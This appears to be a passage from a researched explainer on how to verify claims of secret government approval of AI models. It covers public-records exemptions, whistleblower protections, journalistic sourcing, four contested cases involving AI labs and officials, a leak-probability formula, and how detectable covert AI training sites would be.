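| Test results | Methods and detailed scores | Exemption 4, or 1 if the tests were classified | Anthropic's post of June 30 |
| Agreement | Terms on security and intellectual property | Exemption 4 | NIST's announcements |
| Lutnick's letters | Much of the text, and the list of approved organisations | Exemption 3 (export-control law) and 4 | Anthropic's statement of June 12; press reports quoting the letters |
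| Emails | Junior staff's names, product plans | Exemptions 6 (privacy) and 4 | Emails filed in a lawsuit or published by a committee of Congress |

CAISI can publish its findings when it chooses to. According to NIST, the centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST summarised the findings on its website. For American models, NIST (2025) referred readers to posts by OpenAI and Anthropic about the security improvements they had made after CAISI's tests.

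A separate statute may let CAISI withhold the first item, the results, for up to five years if Anthropic's agreement has the same legal form as one NIST signed with OpenMined, a nonprofit. NIST calls that one a "collaborative research and development agreement."

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* confirms that the original agreement with Anthropic exists. GovCon Wire summarises the promises Anthropic made after the export controls ended, including government access before a release. Neither source replaces the contract's text.

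Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the first letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. That statement fills part of the gap left by the letter, but the company had an interest in making the order look unreasonable. Bloomberg's reporters also saw the letter, so their account is a useful check on Anthropic's.

The emails are the most promising item. Exemption 5 mainly protects discussions within the government, and Anthropic is outside it, so Commerce would have a hard time withholding a message from Fall that told the company to go ahead. Finding no emails would count slightly against a private approval but wouldn't rule one out, because another official might have given it, or Fall might have given it by phone.

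### Whistleblowers

If officials gave an approval by phone, outsiders may learn of it only from someone who was involved. California's frontier AI law forbids labs to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or company managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

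Other whistleblower protections depend on what the person reports. Employees can report securities violations to the SEC, whose rules forbid using confidentiality agreements to stop them. Staff of federal contractors can report serious waste, lawbreaking or danger connected with a contract. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. In Britain, workers can report wrongdoing, but they lose protection if the disclosure itself is a crime.

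These laws mostly protect people who report danger or illegality. A private approval might involve neither, so an employee who told a reporter about it could be fired for breaking a confidentiality agreement. An employee who thought the approval was illegal would be safer telling a regulator or an inspector general than telling a reporter, but the public might then never learn of it.

The limits are stricter for classified information. A lab employee with a security clearance who gives classified defence information to a journalist can go to prison under the Espionage Act, even if the information reveals wrongdoing. The lawful way to report it is to go to an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress, and federal law forbids reprisals against intelligence contractors who do so. But courts rarely review decisions to revoke clearances, and an employee who loses one can no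 longer do classified work.

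## How are claims of private approval checked?

Claims that a government privately approved something usually become public before any record of the approval does. They may come from a podcast guest, a minister, or a reporter's anonymous source. Checking them means tracing them to someone who was present or to a written record from the time.

Take Alder, the hypothetical lab that launched a model in March after showing it to six ministry officials. In May a newspaper reported that the government had approved the model. A reporter who wanted to check the story would:

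1. Find the first statement of the claim. If the story began with an Alder employee's remark that the ministry "seemed fine with it", that remark is what needs checking, because "approved" was the newspaper's word.
2. Break the claim into its parts: who decided, what they decided, under what authority, and whether Alder could have refused.
3. Ask who could know. The six officials and the Alder staff who met them could. An investor who heard about the meeting later can only repeat what someone told him.
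4. Look for a document, such as the ministry's note of the meeting or the message in which Alder's managers set the launch date.
5. Find a second source that doesn't depend on the first. Two officials who heard the story from the same colleague count as one source.
6. Put the claim to both the ministry and Alder, in enough detail that they can answer it.
7. Read the exact wording of any denial.

A carefully worded denial often answers a slightly different question from the one the reporter asked. "The ministry does not approve models" describes the ministry's powers, and it would be true even if an official had phoned Alder and told it to go ahead. In 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Time that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI. That was true, but Time established that AISI did not get the model before its release.

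A refusal to comment is even weaker evidence, because an agency that never discusses individual models will decline to comment whether the claim is true or false.

### Unnamed sources

Under its published rules, the Associated Press allows its reporters to use an unnamed source only for information, not opinion or speculation. The information must be vital to the story and unavailable on the record, and the source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager must know who the source is and approve the use. The agency also normally looks for more than one source and tells readers why the person wanted anonymity.

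The rule about opinion excludes much of what people say about approvals. If an official says "we told the lab on Tuesday that it could go ahead", a reporter can ask a second person to confirm it. The remark to Axios in June 2026 that companies "will not screw with the White House" is an opinion about how companies behave, even if it is well informed.

Readers can use the description of an anonymous source to judge the source's account. "A source close to Anthropic" and "a senior White House official" gave different accounts of the afternoon of June 12, and each had a side to defend. An account that embarrasses the source's own side deserves more weight. "A person familiar with the matter" is the least useful label, since that person may have been in the room or may only have read an email about it.

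The phrase "declined to comment" can mislead too. The Associated Press bars its reporters from using it about someone they are also quoting anonymously. In a newsroom without this rule, a company that "declined to comment" may still have been the story's anonymous source.

### Documents

Reporters can test whether a leaked document is genuine with five checks taught by First Draft, a nonprofit that trained journalists: whether this is the original version, who created it, when, where, and why. For a ministry memo about Alder, a reporter would trace how the memo got from the ministry to them, ask its supposed author about it, and compare details such as job titles and file numbers with genuine memos from the same month. The memo's style alone is weak evidence now that a language model can imitate an agency's letters.

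CBS News learned the importance of the first check in 2004, when it broadcast memos criticising George W. Bush's service in the National Guard. It had only copies, so nobody could test the paper or ink, and critics argued that the typeface came from a modern word processor. The man who supplied the memos then admitted lying about where he got them. CBS said it could not authenticate them and should not have used them.

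Emails are easier to check if the reporter gets the original file. Most large mail systems add a cryptographic signature to each message they send, and the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the signed text. A valid signature proves that the organisation's server sent those words, but not that the person named as the sender typed them. Screenshots and printouts can't be checked this way.

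A genuine document can also be wrong. An official's note that "Alder agreed to wait" is good evidence that the official believed it, but Alder's managers may remember only promising to think about it.

### How wording drifts

When OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it wrote that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", without naming an agency. A machine-written summary of the announcement later changed "the government" to the Department of Defense. The mistake is plausible because OpenAI has a Pentagon contract. But the National Cyber Director's office is a likelier recipient, because the labs sent customer lists there, according to the government's later court papers.

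A reader who started from the summary would have asked the wrong department for records and perhaps concluded from its reply that the story was false. Summaries can also distort vaguer phrases, such as the "green light" for GPT-5.6 in July.

Two accounts can also seem to contradict each other when both are true. In August 2026 Axios reported that labs had commented on a draft of the White House's review framework, while Semafor reported that they had "yet to see details of the framework".

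The labs may have seen the draft but not the final text, though this is an inference, since Semafor did not write that its sources meant the final version. The sources may also have worked in a different part of the company from the people who read the draft. A reporter could settle the question by asking each lab which version it received and when.

### Did Biden officials plan to limit AI to a few companies?

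In May 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen met Biden administration officials to discuss technology policy. After the November election he described the meetings on two podcasts. In *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, Grabien's transcript of part of his conversation with Joe Rogan, he describes a plan for "full government control" of AI, under which the government would regulate and completely control "a small number of large companies". He also said officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups.

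In December 2024, Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that his meetings with the Biden administration had been "absolutely horrifying" and had played a key role in his decision to endorse Donald Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

The recordings confirm what Andreessen claimed, but not what the officials told him. The officials might have predicted that a few large companies would dominate AI, or threatened to keep everyone else out. Andreessen described a threat, while TechCrunch wrote more cautiously that he "walked away believing" the officials favoured government control. He may sincerely have thought the officials were describing a plan when they meant to describe a trend.

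Andreessen also had interests at stake. His firm invests in start-ups, which would lose most from such a plan. He had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, and he and his wife were early investors in The Free Press, which published the interview with Weiss. These interests don't make his account false, and an investor in start-ups is also the person most likely to remember a remark like that.

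Sam Altman disputed the account, saying he had attended meetings with the administration and other companies and had heard no such plan (TechCrunch, *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*). His denial is also weak evidence. He had a reason to reject the story, since OpenAI would have been one of the favoured companies, and he may not have been in the meetings Andreessen described.

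The administration's published policy suggests that it had no plan to confine AI to a few companies. In 2023, Biden ordered agencies to promote competition in AI. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, a Commerce Department agency recommended against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, for the time being. A government with such a plan would very likely have restricted them. But a junior official could still have said something beyond the policy in a private meeting.

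Notes taken during the meetings would be the best check. Andreessen said "we" had the meetings, so at least one colleague was probably with him. The Biden White House also published visitor logs, which might identify the officials. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the meetings took place and alarmed him, but the plan is unproven.

### Did Sam Altman warn officials of a secret Chinese project?

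In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, part of which covered his meetings with US intelligence officials in 2017. According to Kanchwala's (2026) retelling in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, Altman told the officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman reportedly used the warning to argue for government funding for OpenAI.

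According to Somatirtha's *Did Sam Altman Mislead US Officials*, officials who attended the meetings said Altman had no concrete evidence when they pressed him. One recalled him answering, "I've heard things." Intelligence agencies looked into the claim and found no evidence of the project, and an official called the claim a "sales pitch".

The story contains three claims that need different evidence:

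- Altman gave the warning. The officials who reported this were in a position to know, because they were there.
- China had no such project. The agencies' failure to find one supports this, although a secret programme is something that a search can miss.
- Altman knew that the warning was false. This is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what he believed. "I've heard things" fits a man who invented a threat, but it fits a man who repeated a rumour just as well.

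Kanchwala nevertheless begins by writing that Altman reportedly "attempted to deceive" the government into funding "his company". OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so he had less to gain personally than "his company" suggests. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A rumour about a secret project may have grown out of exaggerating this public plan, which covered AI in general, but that is only a guess.

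Many websites repeated the story within days, but all relied on The New Yorker, so they count as one source. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) confirms that the investigation drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who now runs a competitor. Semafor describes the memos as a record of alleged deceptions that led people at OpenAI to question Altman's leadership. They are not notes of the intelligence meetings, so they don't confirm the 2017 story.

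An official's note from 2017 would be much stronger evidence than a memory nine years later. If Altman issued a denial, it would matter whether he denied giving the warning or said he gave it in good faith, because only the first would contradict the officials. For now, the account of the warning is credible but depends on one publication's unnamed sources, and the accusation of deliberate deceit goes beyond what those sources claim.

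### Did OpenAI ask for a federal guarantee?

When a government guarantees a loan, taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower can't, so the borrower pays less interest. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the company's investment in data centres. She soon said the word had "muddied the point". The next day Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). PYMNTS reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI.

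Critics then found a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House on October 27. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025), the AI commentator Gary Marcus and others argued that the letter contradicted Altman's denial.

The letter is genuine. OpenAI hosts it on its website, and it is marked as approved for public release. In it, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made two requests that readers have tended to treat as one.

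One was about a tax credit for investment in semiconductor factories. Lehane wanted Congress to extend it to other parts of the supply chain, including "AI server production; and AI data centers". The credit is worth 35% of eligible investment, so if it covered data centres, $10 billion of eligible spending would cut the owner's tax bill by up to $3.5 billion. OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity, so another company might claim the credit, but OpenAI would probably benefit through lower prices.

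Lehane's other request was for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to help manufacturers expand, for example those producing raw materials such as copper or electricity grid equipment such as transformers. He did not ask in that passage for a guarantee of OpenAI's debts or of loans for its data centres. He separately proposed a "Classified Stargate", data centres for secret government work that private investors would build with government partners, but he did not specify what the government would pay.

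Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* concluded that OpenAI was seeking federal support, "just not for itself directly". That is right about the guarantees but slightly understates OpenAI's own interest in the tax credit, which would have applied to data centres like the ones it uses.

Senator Elizabeth Warren made the opposite mistake in a letter of November 18, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. She wrote that OpenAI had asked the administration to use the Defense Production Act for loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its data centres, but Lehane had mentioned the act in connection with manufacturers and a reserve of raw materials. She also asked officials whether they had met OpenAI about a backstop, and requested the dates, participants and a summary of each discussion. The answers could confirm or rule out a private request.

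In a later letter, from January 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes a stronger document, OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House. The submission supported tax credits, loans and other government help for companies "building AI infrastructure". Because OpenAI is one of those companies, this comes closest to a request for public lending to OpenAI itself, though a loan differs from a guarantee.

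Read literally, Altman's denial is consistent with the documents, because he denied wanting guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, not asking for tax credits or help for suppliers. He later called support for a domestic supply chain "super different" from loan guarantees to OpenAI. The documents prove that OpenAI asked for public support that would have helped it, but not that it asked for a guarantee of its own debt. Friar's remark shows only that one OpenAI executive had such a guarantee in mind.

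### Did the labs break a promise to Britain?

In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given Britain's institute access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The AI Safety Newsletter summarised this as a sign that the companies' commitments had "fallen through". For that to be true, the companies must have promised this access and then failed to provide it.

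The promise dates from June 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models (DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023)). That wording could include access before release but did not guarantee it, since "priority" access could come afterward. In January 2025, Time stated more firmly that Sunak had persuaded each lab at a private meeting to grant access before release.

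Companies and governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and published a text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). In it, the participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice, but no company promised to hand over a model. Governments recognised a growing role in seeing that outside evaluators tested the models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta means the United States.

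In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described a "landmark agreement" on testing models before release. He said the institute would assess the next generation of models "before they are deployed", whereas in the published text it aimed to be ready to assess them, including those due to launch in 2024.

Six days later Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, was more definite, telling MPs that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing before they released their next models (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023)). A minister told the House of Commons that Britain had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing" of models before deployment (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023)).

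The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* repeated the promise with a different list of companies, stating that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to providing access before release. Perrigo (2023), reporting from the summit in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, had been more careful, noting that Sunak had announced early access but that "details were light".

The published text may not include everything that was agreed. Clifford also told the MPs about agreements on model access between the institute and individual companies, under which the companies would not log the testers' questions, but he said he couldn't go into much detail. One of those agreements could contain a firm promise, or Sunak could have described friendly remarks at a meeting as a promise. He was promoting a summit and had reason to describe its results generously. The labs had little reason to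 correct a prime minister in public while they were still negotiating with his officials.

The evidence about what the labs did is better. Politico's report relied on unnamed people, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico on the record, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." His remark is much more consistent with the report than with a lab already sharing its models routinely, though it isn't an admission that Anthropic had withheld a model. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, told Politico that the company's main relationship was with the American institute. In May a committee of MPs wrote that the reports, "if true", would undermine the British institute's work, and asked the government to confirm which models it had tested (Computer Weekly).

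In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it had given the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch (Silicon UK, *Anthropic Launches Newest AI Model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure rare and wrote that the institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind until then. This supports Politico's account of OpenAI and Meta, although Hersey and Politico may have relied on some of the same people.

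Access improved afterwards. That autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of the model before its release and published the results under both governments' names (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament. That total includes tests after release, so it doesn't show which labs gave early access.

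Politico was therefore probably right that most of the labs had not yet shared their models. Whether those labs broke a promise depends on agreements that nobody has published.

### A scale of confidence

Rating each claim separately on the scale makes the cases easier to compare, because a single story can contain both a well-documented fact and a guess.

| Evidence, from strongest to weakest | Claim from the four cases |
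|---|---|
| A signed or official document that neither side disputes | OpenAI asked for a tax credit to cover AI data centres |
| Both parties confirm the claim on the record | Anthropic gave AISI a model before release in autumn 2024 |
| Unnamed people with direct knowledge, plus some support from elsewhere | OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI early access by spring 2024 |
| Unnamed people with direct knowledge, in one publication | Altman warned US officials of a Chinese AGI project in 2017 |
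| Statements by one side, which the published text does not bear out | The labs firmly promised Britain access before release |
| A single interested source | Biden officials planned to limit AI to a few companies |

Two of the accusations lack even the kind of evidence in the bottom row. Nobody has produced a witness who says that OpenAI privately asked for a guarantee of its own debt, or that Altman knew his warning was false. Both accusations are inferred from other facts.

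The scale measures how well the public evidence supports a claim, so a claim near the bottom may still be true. It also combines the reliability of the source with the credibility of the information, which intelligence services often judge separately. NATO's system, for example, grades the source from A to F and the information from 1 to 6. The two grades can differ, as when a usually reliable official passes on an unlikely rumour or a partisan donor accurately describes a meeting.

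New evidence can move a claim several rows at once. If an official who met Andreessen confirmed his account on the record, his claim would rise from the bottom row to the second. A published access agreement from 2023 could strengthen the claim about Britain even more, and would also show which labs had signed.

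## How long could a hidden approval stay hidden?

A lack of public evidence that a government privately approved a model may mean that the approval stayed secret or that it never happened. The more likely it is that a real approval would have left a public trace by now, for example because somebody talked, the stronger the reason to doubt that it happened.

### What silence is worth

A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of hearing nothing if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing nothing if it is false. A reader can multiply it by the odds she gave the claim beforehand to get the odds she should give it now:

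new odds = old odds × P(silence if true) ÷ P(silence if false)

Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the ministry privately approved Alder's model in March, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She guesses that a real approval would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by December. She would then hear nothing 90% of the time if there had been an approval, and always if there hadn't. Nine months of silence should therefore multiply her odds by 0.9, to 0.225, which lowers the probability only slightly, to 18%.

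Suppose someone claims that the ministry secretly built a giant data centre to train a rival to Alder's model. She starts at 20% again, but thinks outsiders would have had a 95% chance of noticing. The ratio is 0.05, so the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0125 and the probability drops to about 1%.

A false claim can also produce apparent evidence, such as a misread email. If the chance of that were also 10%, the ratio for the approval would be 1, and she would learn nothing from silence. A real approval is more likely to surface if reporters have questioned both sides and requested the emails than if nobody knew to ask.

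The hard part is choosing figures like the 10% and the 95%. Past secrets help a little, but researchers can study only the ones that came out.

### Four secrets that came out

Governments have made secret arrangements with technology companies before. Four well-known examples lasted between three years and half a century.

| Arrangement | People who knew | Time hidden | How it came out | What the companies said |
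|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: the NSA collected data from nine US internet companies | Unknown; the NSA had about 30,000 staff | Nearly 6 years (2007–2013) | Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents to reporters | They denied giving the NSA "direct access" to their servers |
| RSA: the NSA reportedly paid a security company to favour its code | Unknown, probably few | About 9 years (2004–2013) | Reuters, citing two people familiar with the contract | RSA denied agreeing to use a generator it knew was flawed |
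| Crypto AG: the CIA and West German intelligence owned a maker of encryption machines | Unknown; only a few at the company | 50 years (1970–2020) | Reporters obtained a secret CIA history | Crypto AG called earlier allegations "pure invention" |
| Room 641A: the NSA tapped internet traffic in an AT&T building | Unknown; few had clearance to enter | About 3 years (2003–2006) | Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came forward with company documents | AT&T would not comment on national security |

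The companies' denials in the PRISM case were narrow. They did hand over data when they received legal orders, which they were not allowed to discuss. Google had published counts of government data requests since 2010, but it had to leave out the secret intelligence orders, so even a company trying to be open published an incomplete record.

RSA reportedly received $10 million to make a random-number generator designed by the NSA the default in one of its products. Anyone who can predict the random numbers in an encryption system may be able to read the messages. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers studied the generator's mathematics and showed that it could contain a back door. The mathematics contained no evidence of a payment, which was not reported until six years later.

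Crypto AG sold its machines to more than 120 governments. One of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, publicly voiced suspicions after Iran jailed him in 1992, and the Baltimore Sun described the NSA's role in 1995. The company denied the claims and stayed in business for over two more decades. Some foreign intelligence services knew more than the public. Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden formed an alliance called Maximator in 1976 and used weaknesses in such machines to read other countries' messages. The alliance's existence also stayed secret until 2020.

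Klein had seen the room and the cables leading to it, an advantage that someone investigating a private approval would lack. But he exposed only part of the arrangement. AT&T had been cooperating with the NSA since 1985 under a programme called FAIRVIEW, whose name became public only in 2013, through Snowden's documents.

One exposure can also lead to another, so a secret that has been safe for years may become much less safe within a week. Klein went public after the New York Times reported in December 2005 that the NSA was eavesdropping without warrants, and the report about RSA followed Snowden's disclosures.

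### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the chance that a secret comes out. If the number of people who know it stays constant, the formula is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the chance of at least one leak within t years, N is the number of people who know, and p is each person's chance of exposing the secret in a given year. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year.

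Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: PRISM, misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. PRISM produced the lowest rate, 4.09 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case produced the highest, about 60 times as high.

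At the PRISM rate, a secret kept by 30 people has a 0.12% chance of exposure over ten years. For 30,000 people over six years, the chance is 50%. That second figure is an assumption rather than a prediction, because Grimes derived the rate by assuming that PRISM had a 50% chance of exposure.

Grimes wanted to test claims that would need huge numbers of people, such as a faked moon landing, for which he counted 411,000 conspirators. His formula gives little reason to expect a small group to be exposed. He calculated that 125 people could keep a secret for a century with no more than a 5% risk of exposure. Even at the FBI rate, 30 people would have only a 7% chance of exposure in ten years. By the same formula, a dozen officials and lab managers who knew about a private approval could easily keep it quiet for a year.

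The original paper also contained a mathematical error. When conspirators died off, its formula allowed the total chance of exposure to rise and then fall, although a secret that has come out can't become secret again. A reader with the username nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out the problem three days after publication. In March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time:

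L = 1 − e^(−∫(1 − (1 − p)^N(t)) dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

The results for groups of constant size did not change. For a one-off event whose participants gradually die, Grimes originally wrote that the risk passed 5% at around 650 people. The corrected figure is about 1,328 people over ten years.

### Problems with the leak rate

The philosopher Hagen raises more serious objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so Grimes estimated his leak rate from failures alone. Someone who studied only burglars in prison would similarly overestimate a burglar's chance of getting caught. Grimes acknowledged the possible bias but argued that the true rate is probably higher than his estimate, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. But Watergate is another exposed secret, so it can't correct the bias.

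In the opposite direction, Grimes deliberately kept the estimated leak rate low by counting everyone at the NSA as a conspirator, although most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM. Nobody has published the number who did know. If it were 300, a figure invented for illustration, the same method would give a leak rate 100 times higher, and the chance that 30 people would fail to keep a secret for ten years would rise from 0.12% to 11%.

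Hagen also argues that the three cases have too little in common to support a general rate. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, while Snowden took great personal risks to reveal classified programmes. A leak doesn't always end a secret either, because, as Hagen points out, people often dismiss confessions and rumours, including some that may be true. Crypto AG survived Bühler's accusations because people dismissed them.

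Hagen, citing fellow philosopher David Coady, adds that many secrets need to last only until they have served their purpose. A private approval may need to stay hidden only until the launch, after which few people might care.

Grimes's model also covers only leaks by insiders. It leaves out other ways a secret can come out, such as the lawsuit that revealed the 28 messages about trusted partners.

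### How fast the US actions of 2026 came out

Several US actions towards AI companies became public within hours, while others took months. Some start dates are uncertain because officials have not disclosed them.

| Action | Began | Became public | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order against two Anthropic models | June 12 | June 12 | Hours | Anthropic |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | By June 26 | June 26 | None after the preview started | OpenAI |
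| Approval of labs' early customers by name | By June 25 | July | Weeks | Unnamed people |
| Messages to labs about those customers | June 25 | October 30 | About 18 weeks | The government's court-related index |
| Request to keep new models from AISI | Probably by September 1 | September 24 | Probably three weeks or more | Unnamed officials |
| Approval of nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers | By May 11 | November 19 | At least six months for the records | A House committee chair |
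| Text of the White House review framework | July 31 | Still unpublished in early December | More than four months so far | Leaks revealed parts of it |

The quickest disclosures came when customers were bound to notice a change. Anthropic had to explain why Fable 5 had stopped working, and OpenAI had to explain why most people couldn't use GPT-5.6. The chip approvals changed nothing that the public would notice. They are also the closest match to a private approval, because officials gave companies permission without announcing it.

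The table doesn't show that such secrets usually last less than six months, because it contains only actions that outsiders have learned about. Grimes's data has the same bias. The table also leaves out longer delays, since a table made in December 2026 can't include an approval from June 2026 that becomes public in 2029. A similar table made a few months after PRISM began would have missed PRISM.

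### What a secret training project would leave behind

Some claims go much further than private approval, such as the claim that a government is secretly training its own frontier model. The project would need chips, electricity, buildings and staff, and researchers have tried to estimate how much of this outsiders could detect.

The best physical clue is cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

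The 10-megawatt limit depends on one open-source study. Its image classifier found every site above that size in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that deliberate concealment could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest of these would be difficult to hide.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, so investigators could in principle check each one. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, which is probably too little to reveal a secret site. A government could spread one training run across several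 such sites. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard, but feasible, for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts of capacity in secret.

A rough calculation shows what 10,000 chips could do. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run project might use 40% of that. Training with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

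In under ten months, a site near the limit of satellite detection could therefore train a model large enough to fall under California's law. Matching the best models of 2026 would probably take several times as much computing.

Chips may be easier to trace than buildings because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't mean knowing where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total.

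The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered the same problem for *Plan A* (2026), its scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. The group estimated, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the optimistic side of this estimate, that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

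The missing 1.4% of the 20.2 million chips is about 280,000 chips. The group says it is very uncertain about its modelling of secret projects. The estimate also assumes that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies, including measures to track chips. Outsiders have no comparable system today, so they would probably find less.

Staff are another source of leaks. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project, and notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. If all of them had known the secret for three years, Grimes's formula would give a 71% chance of exposure. Yet the American public didn't learn of the bomb until the United States used it in August 1945. Most workers knew only their own part of the job, so far fewer people could have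 revealed its purpose. Soviet spies did find out, which shows that a rival government can know about a project that is still secret from the public.

A government could avoid some of these clues by using a publicly known data centre. Satellites would show the building and its cooling towers, but not whose model was running inside.

### What a phone call leaves behind

Suppose an official phones Alder's chief executive to say that the ministry has no objection to the launch. Alder has already bought its chips and trained its model, and its data centre uses the same amount of electricity with or without the call. Satellite photographs of every building Alder owns would therefore not show whether it had permission.

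The call might leave an entry in a phone log or calendar and a message telling staff to go ahead, and a few people might remember it. Outsiders rarely see those records, and the people involved may all prefer to keep quiet because disclosure would raise questions about the ministry's legal authority and make Alder look as if it needs permission.

If the official asked Alder to wait, the delay could reveal the call. But Alder could say that it needed more time for safety work, and this might be true. If the official gave permission before the planned launch date, there would be no delay to explain.

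A standing system of secret approvals would be harder to hide than a single approval. If each approval had an independent 10% chance of becoming public within a year, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten became public. A reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that such a system existed should lower that to about 8% after a year without any disclosures. For a single approval, the same reader should go from 20% to only about 18%.
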